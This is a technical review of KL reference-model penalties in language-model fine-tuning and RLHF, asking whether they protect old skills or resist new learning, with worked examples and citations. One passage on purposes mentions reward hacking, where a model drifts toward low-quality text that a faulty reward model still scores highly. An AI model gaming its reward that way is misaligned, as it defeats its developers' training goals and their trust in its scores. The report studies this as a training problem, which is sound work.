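# Do reference-model penalties protect a language model's existing capabilities or resist the change being trained?

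## What is a reference-model penalty, and what is it for?

A reference-model penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that grows as the model moves away from an earlier, frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. Developers use it when they train an already capable model further, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to Nathan Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), most RLHF implementations still had such a penalty in 2026.

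Further training causes unwanted changes in a model as well as intended ones. For example, a model that learns chemistry may get worse at writing code. The penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, intended or not, so it could preserve the model's coding ability, limit how much chemistry it learns, or do some of each.

### Probabilities, training and the reference model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. This assignment is called a policy and written π(y | x).

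Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. The model uses largely the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on chemistry can also change its answers to questions about other subjects.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply the responses, and training raises the probability of each supplied token given the ones before it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a reward function scores them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgments of which response is better. For tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems with known solutions, a program can score the responses.

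The reference model is usually a copy of the model from the start of the current round of training. In RLHF, it is most often a model already trained to follow instructions, though Lambert notes that developers sometimes use a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

### KL divergence and the standard objective

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the definition is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

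where the sum runs over all responses y. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order of the two matters, because the first distribution supplies the weights for the average.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. After training, the model gives each answer 0.5. The reverse KL, KL(trained model ‖ reference model), is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The forward KL, KL(reference model ‖ trained model), is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The table adds a second training result, in which the model gives B almost no probability.

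| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, B promoted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Trained, B abandoned | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The forward KL is about the same for both changes. The reverse KL is five times as large for promoting an answer that was unlikely under the reference model as for dropping that answer.

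RLHF normally uses the reverse direction, partly because it is easy to estimate. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but the training code can sample a response from the model in training, compute its log-probability under both models and take the difference. Averaged over many samples, that difference is the reverse KL. The standard objective is then to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

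that is, the expected reward minus β times the divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref. Both terms are averages over the training prompts and over the model's own responses to them. The penalty strength β sets the exchange rate between reward and nats. At β = 0 the reference model has no influence. As β grows, the best policy under this objective, which has an exact formula, comes ever closer to π_ref.

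The same objective can be written as a correction to the reward of each response: r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). With β = 0.1, a response that training has made 148 times more likely (5 nats) loses 0.5 from its reward. The deduction depends only on the two probabilities, so it is the same whether the response corrects an old mistake or introduces a new one. Only the reward term can distinguish these cases, and only on the prompts in the training set.

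### Where the idea came from

The penalty comes partly from continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another. A central problem in that field is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses an old task while learning a new one. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) addressed this problem for image classifiers whose original training data was no longer available. Li and Hoiem recorded the old network's output probabilities on the new task's images, then trained the network to label those images correctly while still reproducing the recorded outputs. This is an output-space penalty, equivalent to forward KL divergence up to a constant and some smoothing of the probabilities.

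The method's effect on the new task varied with the starting network. When a network trained on ImageNet (photographs of objects) learned to tell bird species apart with this method, it was 3.8 points more accurate on ImageNet than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.7 points more accurate on the birds. When the starting network had been trained on indoor and outdoor scenes instead, the method left it 4.6 points more accurate on the scenes than ordinary fine-tuning did, but 1.0 point less accurate on the birds.

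In the same year, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) penalized changes to the model's parameters instead of its outputs. Its method, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes moving each parameter away from its old value, more heavily for parameters that mattered more to the old task.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a frozen reference model in reinforcement learning for sequence generation. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs, kept a fixed copy, and then rewarded the network for following rules of melody while penalizing its KL divergence from the copy. Tuning reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated stretches from 63.3% to almost zero. A network trained on the melody rules alone drifted until the fixed copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is close to choosing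 at random among the 38 options. The penalized networks stayed closer to the songs. Because the experiments involved only melodies and molecules, they are a precedent for language models but hardly evidence about them.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the penalty to large pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 against a reward model built from human comparisons, using the per-response correction given above. In a task where the model had to continue a story cheerfully, they let it move 10 nats from its starting point over 24 tokens. At that distance, a typical continuation was about 22,000 times more likely under the trained model than under the reference.

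### Four purposes

Researchers have given several reasons for the penalty, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

In 2019, the most visible concern was keeping text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Without a penalty, in a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The penalty did not control what the text said, however. In one run, a programming error flipped the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model toward natural language, and the model learned to write well-formed, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

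A second purpose is to limit the exploitation of a faulty reward. A reward model learns from a particular range of responses, and its scores outside that range may be worthless. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues wanted the KL term to keep summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) similarly explains that the term helps prevent reward hacking, in which a model drifts toward unnatural or low-quality text that still scores highly. Here developers want the penalty to resist the change being trained, because some of what the reward encourages is not worth learning.

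The penalty may also stabilize optimization. Reverse KL is the average of ln π minus the average of ln π_ref. The first term is the negative of the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, so penalizing the divergence rewards the model for keeping its answers varied. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists this as a separate purpose of the penalty, because it helps keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response.

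The last purpose, and the most relevant here, is to preserve abilities that the training does not exercise. Jaques and colleagues wanted the network to retain what it had learned from data. In RLHF, this benefit seems to have been a by-product. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes KL regularization as a heuristic for stability and against reward hacking that practitioners then found also reduced forgetting. But the early evidence is mixed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model got worse during RLHF on public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense inference and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text greatly reduced these declines without lowering human preference scores. Those updates train the model on old material, which a KL penalty on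 the training prompts does not do.

How much these purposes matter depends on the training. A program that checks a mathematical answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. In *Lecture 10* (2026), Lambert reports that several recent recipes for reasoning models and agents omit the penalty.

### How to tell protection from resistance

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found both effects. They trained a network on one digit-recognition task and then on others with the pixels rearranged. With an equally strong penalty on every parameter, the network retained much of its performance on the first task but could not learn the second properly. With a penalty weighted by each parameter's importance to the first task, it retained the first and learned the second. If they had measured only the first task, both penalties would have seemed successful.

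So any test needs two measurements. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, define them simply: the change in accuracy on the new task, and the change in average accuracy on a set of older tasks, each relative to the model before training. The first is the new-task gain. The second, with its sign reversed, is forgetting. Two hypotheses about the penalty then come apart:

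- If the penalty protects, a penalized model forgets less than an unpenalized model with the same new-task gain.
- If it mainly resists, a penalized model forgets less only because it has gained less. Training for a shorter time, or in smaller steps, would have done as well.

In continual learning, the failure in the second case is called intransigence. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (2026) contrasts it with forgetting and defines it as the shortfall on the new task compared with a model trained on all the data together. In the limit of a very large β, a model would show no forgetting and complete intransigence. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the argument that an ordinary KL penalty, which applies to the whole response distribution, also holds the model to its old errors and so may restrict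 exploration and learning of the target task.

Comparing one run with the penalty to one without can rarely decide between the hypotheses, because the two runs will almost never reach the same gain. Using the same β also doesn't guarantee that models move the same distance from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

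The better test is to train many models with each method, varying β, the learning rate and other settings, and plot each model's performance on the new task against its performance on older tasks. A method's Pareto frontier is the best older-task performance it reached at each level of new-task performance. A penalty that protects existing capabilities produces models beyond the frontier of unpenalized training, whereas one that only resists change moves models along that frontier. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method to draw these frontiers for SFT and for reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty.

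Learning rate and batch size can strongly affect how much a model forgets, even without a reference model. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task with plain SFT and compared two combinations of these settings. The gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on the older ones. An experimenter who used the harsher settings for the unpenalized baseline and the gentler ones for a penalized model could therefore wrongly attribute about nine points of retention to the penalty. Joshi and colleagues also warn against using new tasks on which the model is already near its ceiling, because a method can then appear to retain old skills simply by learning little.

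Comparing methods at only one limit on forgetting can mislead. The same researchers compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model learns on its own responses from a copy of itself that can see a worked example. On bar-exam questions, with at most 2 points of forgetting allowed, the methods looked roughly equal, with best gains of 7.3 points for SFT and 8.6 for self-distillation. With 3 points allowed, SFT's best gain was still 7.3 points, but self-distillation's rose to 18.5.

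One way to check whether a penalty merely resists change is to compare it with a lower learning rate, as Li and Hoiem did in 2016. In their ImageNet-to-birds experiment, cutting the learning rate of the shared layers to a tenth raised old-task accuracy from 50.9% to 52.2% but lowered new-task accuracy from 57.0% to 54.9%. Their output penalty did better on both, with 54.7% on the old task and 57.7% on the new one, so slower learning does not explain its benefit for that pair of tasks. They also varied the penalty strength and compared the results with those of a method that penalized changes in the network's internal features. The output penalty had a clear advantage for one pair of tasks and none for another.

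Much of the RLHF literature instead plots reward against KL divergence from the reference model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), for example, compares methods by sweeping β and plotting this trade-off. The curve shows how much reward a method obtains per nat of divergence. It doesn't measure older skills, so a method can score well on it even if the model forgets them, unless divergence on the training prompts happens to track forgetting elsewhere.

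## On the prompts being trained, which changes does the penalty make expensive?

The penalty measures, in nats, how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and some changes incur a much larger penalty than others. For the training prompts, a little algebra gives the exact penalty for each change, at least for an idealized model that can take on any distribution of responses. Much of the dispute over whether the penalty protects existing capabilities or resists the change being trained depends on that algebra and on how far real models depart from it.

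### The best policy under the penalty

Take one prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, then dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π_ref(y) + β ln Z. Substitute this into the standard objective and the reference terms cancel:

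E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible policy is π*. Training with a reverse-KL penalty therefore moves the model toward a single target determined by the reward, the reference model and β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

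The useful quantity is the odds between two responses:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β ).

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then at β = 0.1 the odds of the right answer against the wrong one rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the optimal trained model keeps the reference model's odds between them for any value of β. For example, if a problem has two valid proofs and the reference model writes one 15 times as often as the other, the optimal trained model does too.

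When the rewards differ, β determines how much higher an answer's reward must be before the optimal model favors it over a more familiar answer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give an example with two good answers. One earns 0.75 and has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. The other earns 1.0 but has a log-probability of −5.95, which makes it about 6.7 times less likely. The two become equally probable at β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.13. Below that value, the optimal model favors the better answer. Above it, the penalty resists the change being trained, and the optimal model favors the familiar answer even though the reward function correctly scores the other one higher.

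Under the same formula, the penalty also protects some existing capabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards that only distinguish right from wrong. Without a penalty, every policy that is always right scores the same, so a model that has memorized one correct answer does as well as one that can produce a thousand. With a penalty, as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Of all the policies that are always right, this one is closest to the reference in reverse KL. So even a tiny penalty, in principle, preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers, which the reward does not distinguish.

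### Accuracy, right answers and wrong answers

A single number of nats mixes together changes that a developer would want to treat differently. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* separates them, and on that basis proposes a narrower penalty called correctness-conditioned KL regularization (CoKL). Let q be the probability that the reference model answers a prompt correctly and z the same probability for the trained model. Write π⁺ for a policy's distribution over answers given that the answer is right, and π⁻ for its distribution given that the answer is wrong. The forward KL then splits exactly:

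KL(π_ref ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ z) + q · KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − q) · KL(π_ref⁻ ‖ π⁻).

KL(q ‖ z) compares only the two models' chances of being right. The other parts measure how probability has shifted among the right answers and among the wrong ones. Reverse KL splits the same way, with the two distributions in each part swapped and with weights of z and 1 − z.

These weights can differ greatly from what a developer wants. For example, suppose a prompt has two right answers, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D, and the reference model is right 20% of the time.

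| Model | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time, same spreads | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| B almost abandoned | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D almost abandoned | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.796 | 0.004 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

The penalty is largest for the improvement in accuracy that the training is meant to produce, and smallest for losing a valid answer. It penalizes swapping one wrong answer for another four times as much as losing the valid one, because the reference model is wrong four times as often as it is right. If the reference model were usually right, the weights would favor the right answers. A full KL penalty therefore protects what deserves protection best on prompts where the model already does well, and worst on the ones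 it most needs to learn.

Of the three parts, only the spread among right answers is plainly worth keeping on a training prompt. The coin-like part does guard against a fall in accuracy, but there the reward already pushes accuracy up. It would matter more on retention prompts, where nothing in the new task's reward stops accuracy from falling. (In its training experiments, the CoKL paper applies the penalties to earlier math problems, not to the chat prompts then being learned.)

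The case against protecting wrong answers is a little weaker than the algebra suggests. A checker that scores only the final number gives zero to both a readable solution with one slip and a page of gibberish, but a developer may well care which of them the model produces. Open-ended tasks have no natural boundary between right and wrong, so CoKL needs a score threshold to create one.

### Answers the reference model almost never gives

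The CoKL paper proves that a full KL penalty in either direction leaves a gap in correctness. For any β above zero and any reference model that is sometimes but not always right, the optimal model is right more often than the reference but still not always. With rewards of 1 and 0, its chance of being right is

- under reverse KL, the z* for which z*/(1 − z*) = [ q/(1 − q) ] · exp(1/β);
- under forward KL, z* = [ 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ] / 2.

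Both values fall toward q as β grows and rise toward 1 as β shrinks. In both cases, the optimal model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among right answers and among wrong ones. If the penalty covers only the relative probabilities among right answers, the optimal model is always right and still matches the reference model on those probabilities. This is Dymetman's filtered model, reached at any β rather than only in the limit.

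The theorem establishes that the gap exists but not that it is large. Its size depends heavily on how often the reference model already succeeds, as the formulas show at β = 0.1:

| Reference model's chance of being right (q) | Optimum under reverse KL | Optimum under forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9998 | 0.92 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Reverse KL barely hinders a model from learning to always give a correct answer that the reference already gives one time in five, but it almost completely blocks one that the reference gives one time in a million. Dymetman shows that a model which is always right must diverge from the reference by at least −ln q nats, where q is the probability that the reference answers correctly. This minimum is 1.6, 9.2 and 13.8 nats for the three rows. Multiplied by β, these become penalties of 0.16, 0.92 and 1.38. The gain in reward can never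 exceed 1, so in the last row the penalty for full correctness is larger than the gain.

Forward KL instead averages over the reference model's own responses. A right answer that the reference hardly ever gives has almost no weight in that average, so promoting it adds almost nothing to the penalty. Nearly all of the penalty comes from suppressing the usual wrong answers. When q is tiny, reducing them to 10% of responses adds about 2.3 nats, and reducing them to 1% adds 4.6. The optimal error rate is then close to β, however rare the right answer was. For the common case in the top row, forward KL resists the change much more than reverse KL does, leaving 8% of answers wrong compared with 0.02%.

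These figures depend on β as much as on q. Under reverse KL, the optimal model is right about half the time when q is near exp(−1/β). That is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1, around 10⁻⁴⁴ at β = 0.01, and around 10⁻⁴³⁴ at β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. No training run will sample an answer that rare. So with a very small β and rewards of 1 and 0, the reverse-KL optimum allows practically any gain in accuracy that the model could discover. If such a penalty still slows learning, the cause must be how training proceeds rather than the optimum itself.

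The same β can therefore have very different effects on two starting models. Dymetman calculates that a developer aiming for 90% correctness needs a β of about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy directly and calculating β from an estimate of the starting accuracy.

Rare answers are also hard to reinforce for a reason unrelated to the reference model. On-policy training can only reward responses the model has produced. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt. If all of them are wrong, they get the same score and the reward provides no learning signal. With eight samples per prompt, the chance of at least one right answer is 83% when q = 0.2. It falls to 0.08%, or one group in 1,250, when q = 10⁻⁴, and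 to one group in 125,000 when q = 10⁻⁶.

A model that starts at one in a million would therefore seldom learn the answer even without a penalty (β = 0). If a penalized model fails on such a prompt, an experimenter can't attribute the failure to the penalty without checking that an unpenalized model succeeds. Groups with no right answer also occur on much easier prompts. In the CoKL paper, the reference model had solved each math prompt used for the penalty at least once in eight attempts. During training, 16% of the groups sampled from a 0.6-billion-parameter model still contained no right answer, as did 3% of those from a 4-billion-parameter model.

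In practice, q can change during training. Training on easier problems can make a hard problem's solution more likely, until it begins to appear in samples. A penalty could interfere with this gradual increase long before training gets near the optimum. The formulas describe only where training should end, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Does the objective call for a collapsed model?

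Preserving the reference model's odds can limit the diversity of the trained model's responses. Models often produce less varied responses after reinforcement learning, and in extreme cases, called mode collapse, they give nearly the same response every time. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective often specifies this loss of diversity, so a perfect optimizer with unlimited computing power would produce it too. They call a target diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and they identify two common ways a target can fail to meet this definition.

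When β, the weight on the penalty, is small, even a slight difference in reward can make the target distribution strongly favor one response. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the target makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. A reward model will seldom give two good essays exactly the same score, so the target puts nearly all its probability on a single essay.

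In the other case, the reference model gives unequal probabilities to answers that earn equal rewards, which is normal when a program checks mathematical answers. The target keeps the reference odds between those answers, and lowering β does not shift them toward the less familiar one. Switching to forward KL changes the optimum, making probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)) for a constant Λ larger than any reward, but equal rewards still leave the reference odds in place.

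The optimum under a KL penalty gives every response a nonzero probability, but this does little to ensure variety, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every response keeps a nonzero probability.

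It is less clear that the penalty causes the collapse. When small reward differences are the cause, a larger β reduces the collapse, and without the penalty the optimum contains only the top-scoring response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the KL term as a force against it that needs careful tuning. When the cause is an uneven reference model, the penalty protects that model's existing proportions among right answers, including the imbalance. This preserves a wide range of answers if the model started with one, but it also keeps a valid method rare if the model seldom used it.

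GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1. They varied β and the random seed. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model favored.

They then changed the rewards in a way that in effect tests whether the penalty favors answers that are likely under the reference model. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, takes the good answer z that is most likely under the reference model and gives every other good answer y the same reward as z plus a bonus of β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ). The bonus exactly offsets y's disadvantage from being less likely than z under the reference model, so the new target gives all good answers equal probability. In many runs with this method, the model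 learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

On open-ended chat prompts, the benefit was smaller and less uniform. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.01 distinct kinds of response on average. After ordinary training with RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it gave 3.88. With the adjusted rewards, it gave 4.14 under reverse KL and 4.62 under forward KL. A separate measure of diversity in meaning hardly changed and stayed below the untrained model's level in every case.

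The experiment with 1 and 2 only partly fits the theory. When both numbers earn the same reward, the optimum should keep the starting model's ratio. If that model outputs 1 three times as often as 2, the trained model should too, rather than dropping 2 altogether. A total collapse requires either a very lopsided starting model or training that overshot the optimum. Some runs evidently settled on 2, the number the starting model outputs less often. The formula never favors that number when the rewards are equal, so something other than the optimum must have affected the results.

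One possible explanation, from Dymetman, is that a real network may be unable to represent the target, so training produces something else. A model that writes token by token can easily memorize one right answer, but reproducing thousands of them in their original proportions is hard. When β is small, any gain in accuracy outweighs almost any loss of resemblance to the reference, so training favors the narrow policy of repeating one answer.

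Dymetman's illustration uses strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a string as correct if it starts and ends with the same symbol. Nine strings are correct, but the model must choose the last symbol without access to the first. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given almost half its probability to the six correct strings other than 000, 111 and 222. A policy with the same restriction as the trained model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it would have been correct only about 39% of the time. This model therefore faced a tradeoff between accuracy and variety, and a small β favored accuracy. It is uncertain whether large language models are constrained in a comparable way, and Dymetman presents the link to mode collapse as a qualitative prediction,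 not a guarantee.

This account also helps resolve an older disagreement about the direction of the divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on some high-probability regions of a target and neglect others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives a similar diagnosis. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the common belief behind such explanations, arguing that a flexible enough model reaches the same target whichever direction is minimized in training, so the target's shape matters more. Both views can be true, because the direction matters a great deal only when the model cannot match its target.

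### A few tokens can carry most of the cost

The analysis so far treats a response as a single choice, but a language model chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens in sequence. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes the penalty this way, adding up the difference in log-probability at each token, so a token whose probabilities have not changed adds nothing.

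Suppose the reference model goes wrong at one step of a 500-token solution, giving the right token a probability of 0.01, and training raises this to 0.9. If we treat all the other possible tokens at that step as one, this adds about 3.8 nats to the penalty. If the remaining 499 tokens in the solution each shift slightly, adding 0.001 nats apiece, they add about 0.5 nats in total, so one token accounts for nearly nine tenths of the penalty.

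Small changes can add up to a large penalty when they affect every token. A new tone or format that added 0.02 nats per token would add 10 nats over the same 500 tokens, well over twice as much as correcting the mistake. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a related result for its own training method: if a change affects a fixed fraction of the reasoning tokens, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The penalty is useful here because it restrains widespread changes of style more than a correction confined to one place, although a localized change isn't necessarily a correction.

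The changes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seem to be concentrated in a small share of tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after such training and found that replacing a small share of the original model's tokens with the trained model's was enough to recover the trained model's accuracy. It also found that training updates concentrate on tokens to which the model gives a low probability, which are the tokens that reverse KL penalizes most. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, found by comparing next-token probabilities before and after training at every position of the same text.

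*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) examined what the penalty does at such points. The researchers trained an 85-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it numbers one or two digits longer. Most of the written steps were no harder than before. The model failed at a handful of "critical tokens", where it had to handle the extra digit and tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. Any error at one of these tokens made the final answer wrong.

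The original model was also less certain at these critical tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, its certainty there was 0.33 below its average elsewhere for N = 3 and 0.13 below for N = 7. Vassoyan and colleagues used this to modify the penalty, multiplying each token's term by the original model's certainty raised to a chosen power. With a power of 10, a token with a certainty of 0.87 gets about a quarter of its usual penalty, while a token with a certainty of 1 keeps the full penalty.

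Vassoyan and colleagues compared the standard penalty with a lighter, modified one on a model that had learned sums of up to seven digits and now had to learn eight. The model with the modified penalty did significantly better. Its probability of choosing correctly at two critical tokens rose and stayed high. Under the standard penalty, the same probabilities repeatedly fell back to about where they had started, and Vassoyan and colleagues think the penalty was probably the cause. This is fairly direct evidence of resistance, since the standard penalty appears to have undone the correction that the reward was training. But the model was tiny and the task artificial. The learning curves cover eight-digit sums, so they don't show whether the lighter penalty also preserved the older skill.

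The modified penalty relies on the original model being uncertain where it is wrong. When the model is confidently wrong, the penalty for correcting it is much larger. If the right token in the 500-token example had started at a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the penalty for raising it to 0.9 would be about 12 nats instead of 3.8, and weighting by certainty would barely reduce that penalty. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with overconfidence.

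*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) isolated this effect outside language modeling. It kept a reference policy's average behavior fixed, at 60% of the best achievable performance, and varied only the policy's confidence. As the policy became more confident and its spread narrowed toward zero, the KL terms and training gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed entirely.

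## Can a penalty on the training prompts protect skills those prompts never use?

When a model is trained only on chemistry prompts, the KL penalty doesn't measure whether its answers to programming questions get worse. The penalty could still protect coding ability indirectly, because keeping the chemistry answers close to the reference model's may also keep the shared parameters close to their old values. A small linear model shows how much protection this can provide.

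### Two weights and two tasks

Let training change the model's weights by a small vector δ. To a first approximation, the outputs on the new task then change by J_B·δ and the outputs on the old task by J_A·δ, where J_B and J_A record how strongly each output responds to each weight. Suppose the new task calls for an output change of r, and training minimizes the squared error ½‖J_B·δ − r‖². An output-space penalty on the training prompts adds (β/2)‖J_B·δ‖². (KL divergence is also roughly quadratic for small changes, so the squared penalty is a fair stand-in.) Completing the square gives

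½‖J_B·δ − r‖² + (β/2)‖J_B·δ‖² = ((1 + β)/2) · ‖J_B·δ − r/(1 + β)‖² + a constant.

Penalized training is therefore ordinary training toward a smaller target, r/(1 + β). Gradient descent from the reference model finds the smallest weight change, δ, that reaches its target, and δ is proportional to that target. So the penalty multiplies δ by 1/(1 + β), which scales the learning, J_B·δ, and the forgetting, J_A·δ, by the same factor. A penalty on the old task's outputs, (λ/2)‖J_A·δ‖², can change the direction of δ as well as its length.

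Suppose a model has two weights, with J_B = (1, 2) for the new task and J_A = (1, 1) for the old one, and training aims to change the new-task output by 1. Without a penalty, the weights move by (0.2, 0.4), which changes the new-task output by 0.2 + 2 · 0.4 = 1 and the old-task output by 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. With a penalty of β = 1 on the new task, the weights move half as far, so the new-task output changes by 0.5 and the old-task output changes by 0.3. With a strong penalty on the old task instead, the weights move by (−1, 1), which changes the new-task output by −1 + 2 = 1 and the old-task output by −1 + 1 = 0.

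The result depends on how the two tasks overlap. The table keeps J_B at (1, 2) and varies the old task.

| Old task (J_A) | No penalty | New-task penalty, β = 1 | Strong old-task penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping: (1, 1) | gain 1, forgetting 0.6 | gain 0.5, forgetting 0.3 | gain 1, forgetting 0 |
| Same sensitivities: (1, 2) | gain 1, forgetting 1 | gain 0.5, forgetting 0.5 | gain 0, forgetting 0 |
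| No overlap: (2, −1) | gain 1, forgetting 0 | gain 0.5, forgetting 0 | gain 1, forgetting 0 |

In the middle row, the two outputs always change together, so no penalty can separate them. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) proves the general version of this result for a model that trains only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. If the weight change needed for the new task changes no old-task output, the model can learn the new task without forgetting. If both tasks use the same direction in weight space but need different values along it, some loss is unavoidable.

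The penalty can look better than this if an experimenter measures losses instead of outputs. In the first row, β = 1 cuts the new-task loss from 0.5 to 0.125, three quarters of the possible improvement, while the old-task loss rises by only 0.045, a quarter of the 0.18 rise without the penalty. But an unpenalized run that stops halfway produces exactly the same model, so by the test set out at the start of this report, the penalty is only resisting change.

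Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derive a general formula for how much forgetting a new task will cause, based on the overlap between J_A and J_B. (In the example, the overlap is 1·1 + 1·2 = 3, and dividing by J_B's squared length, 5, gives the 0.6.) In real networks where only a final linear layer was trainable, the formula predicted the direction of the old-task drift almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.994 for one image network and even closer to 1 for image transformers. When all the weights are trained, J_A and J_B change during training, so the formula is a local approximation. Störk reports that a similar fixed-feature prediction had a correlation of only about 0.4 with actual forgetting in some deep networks.

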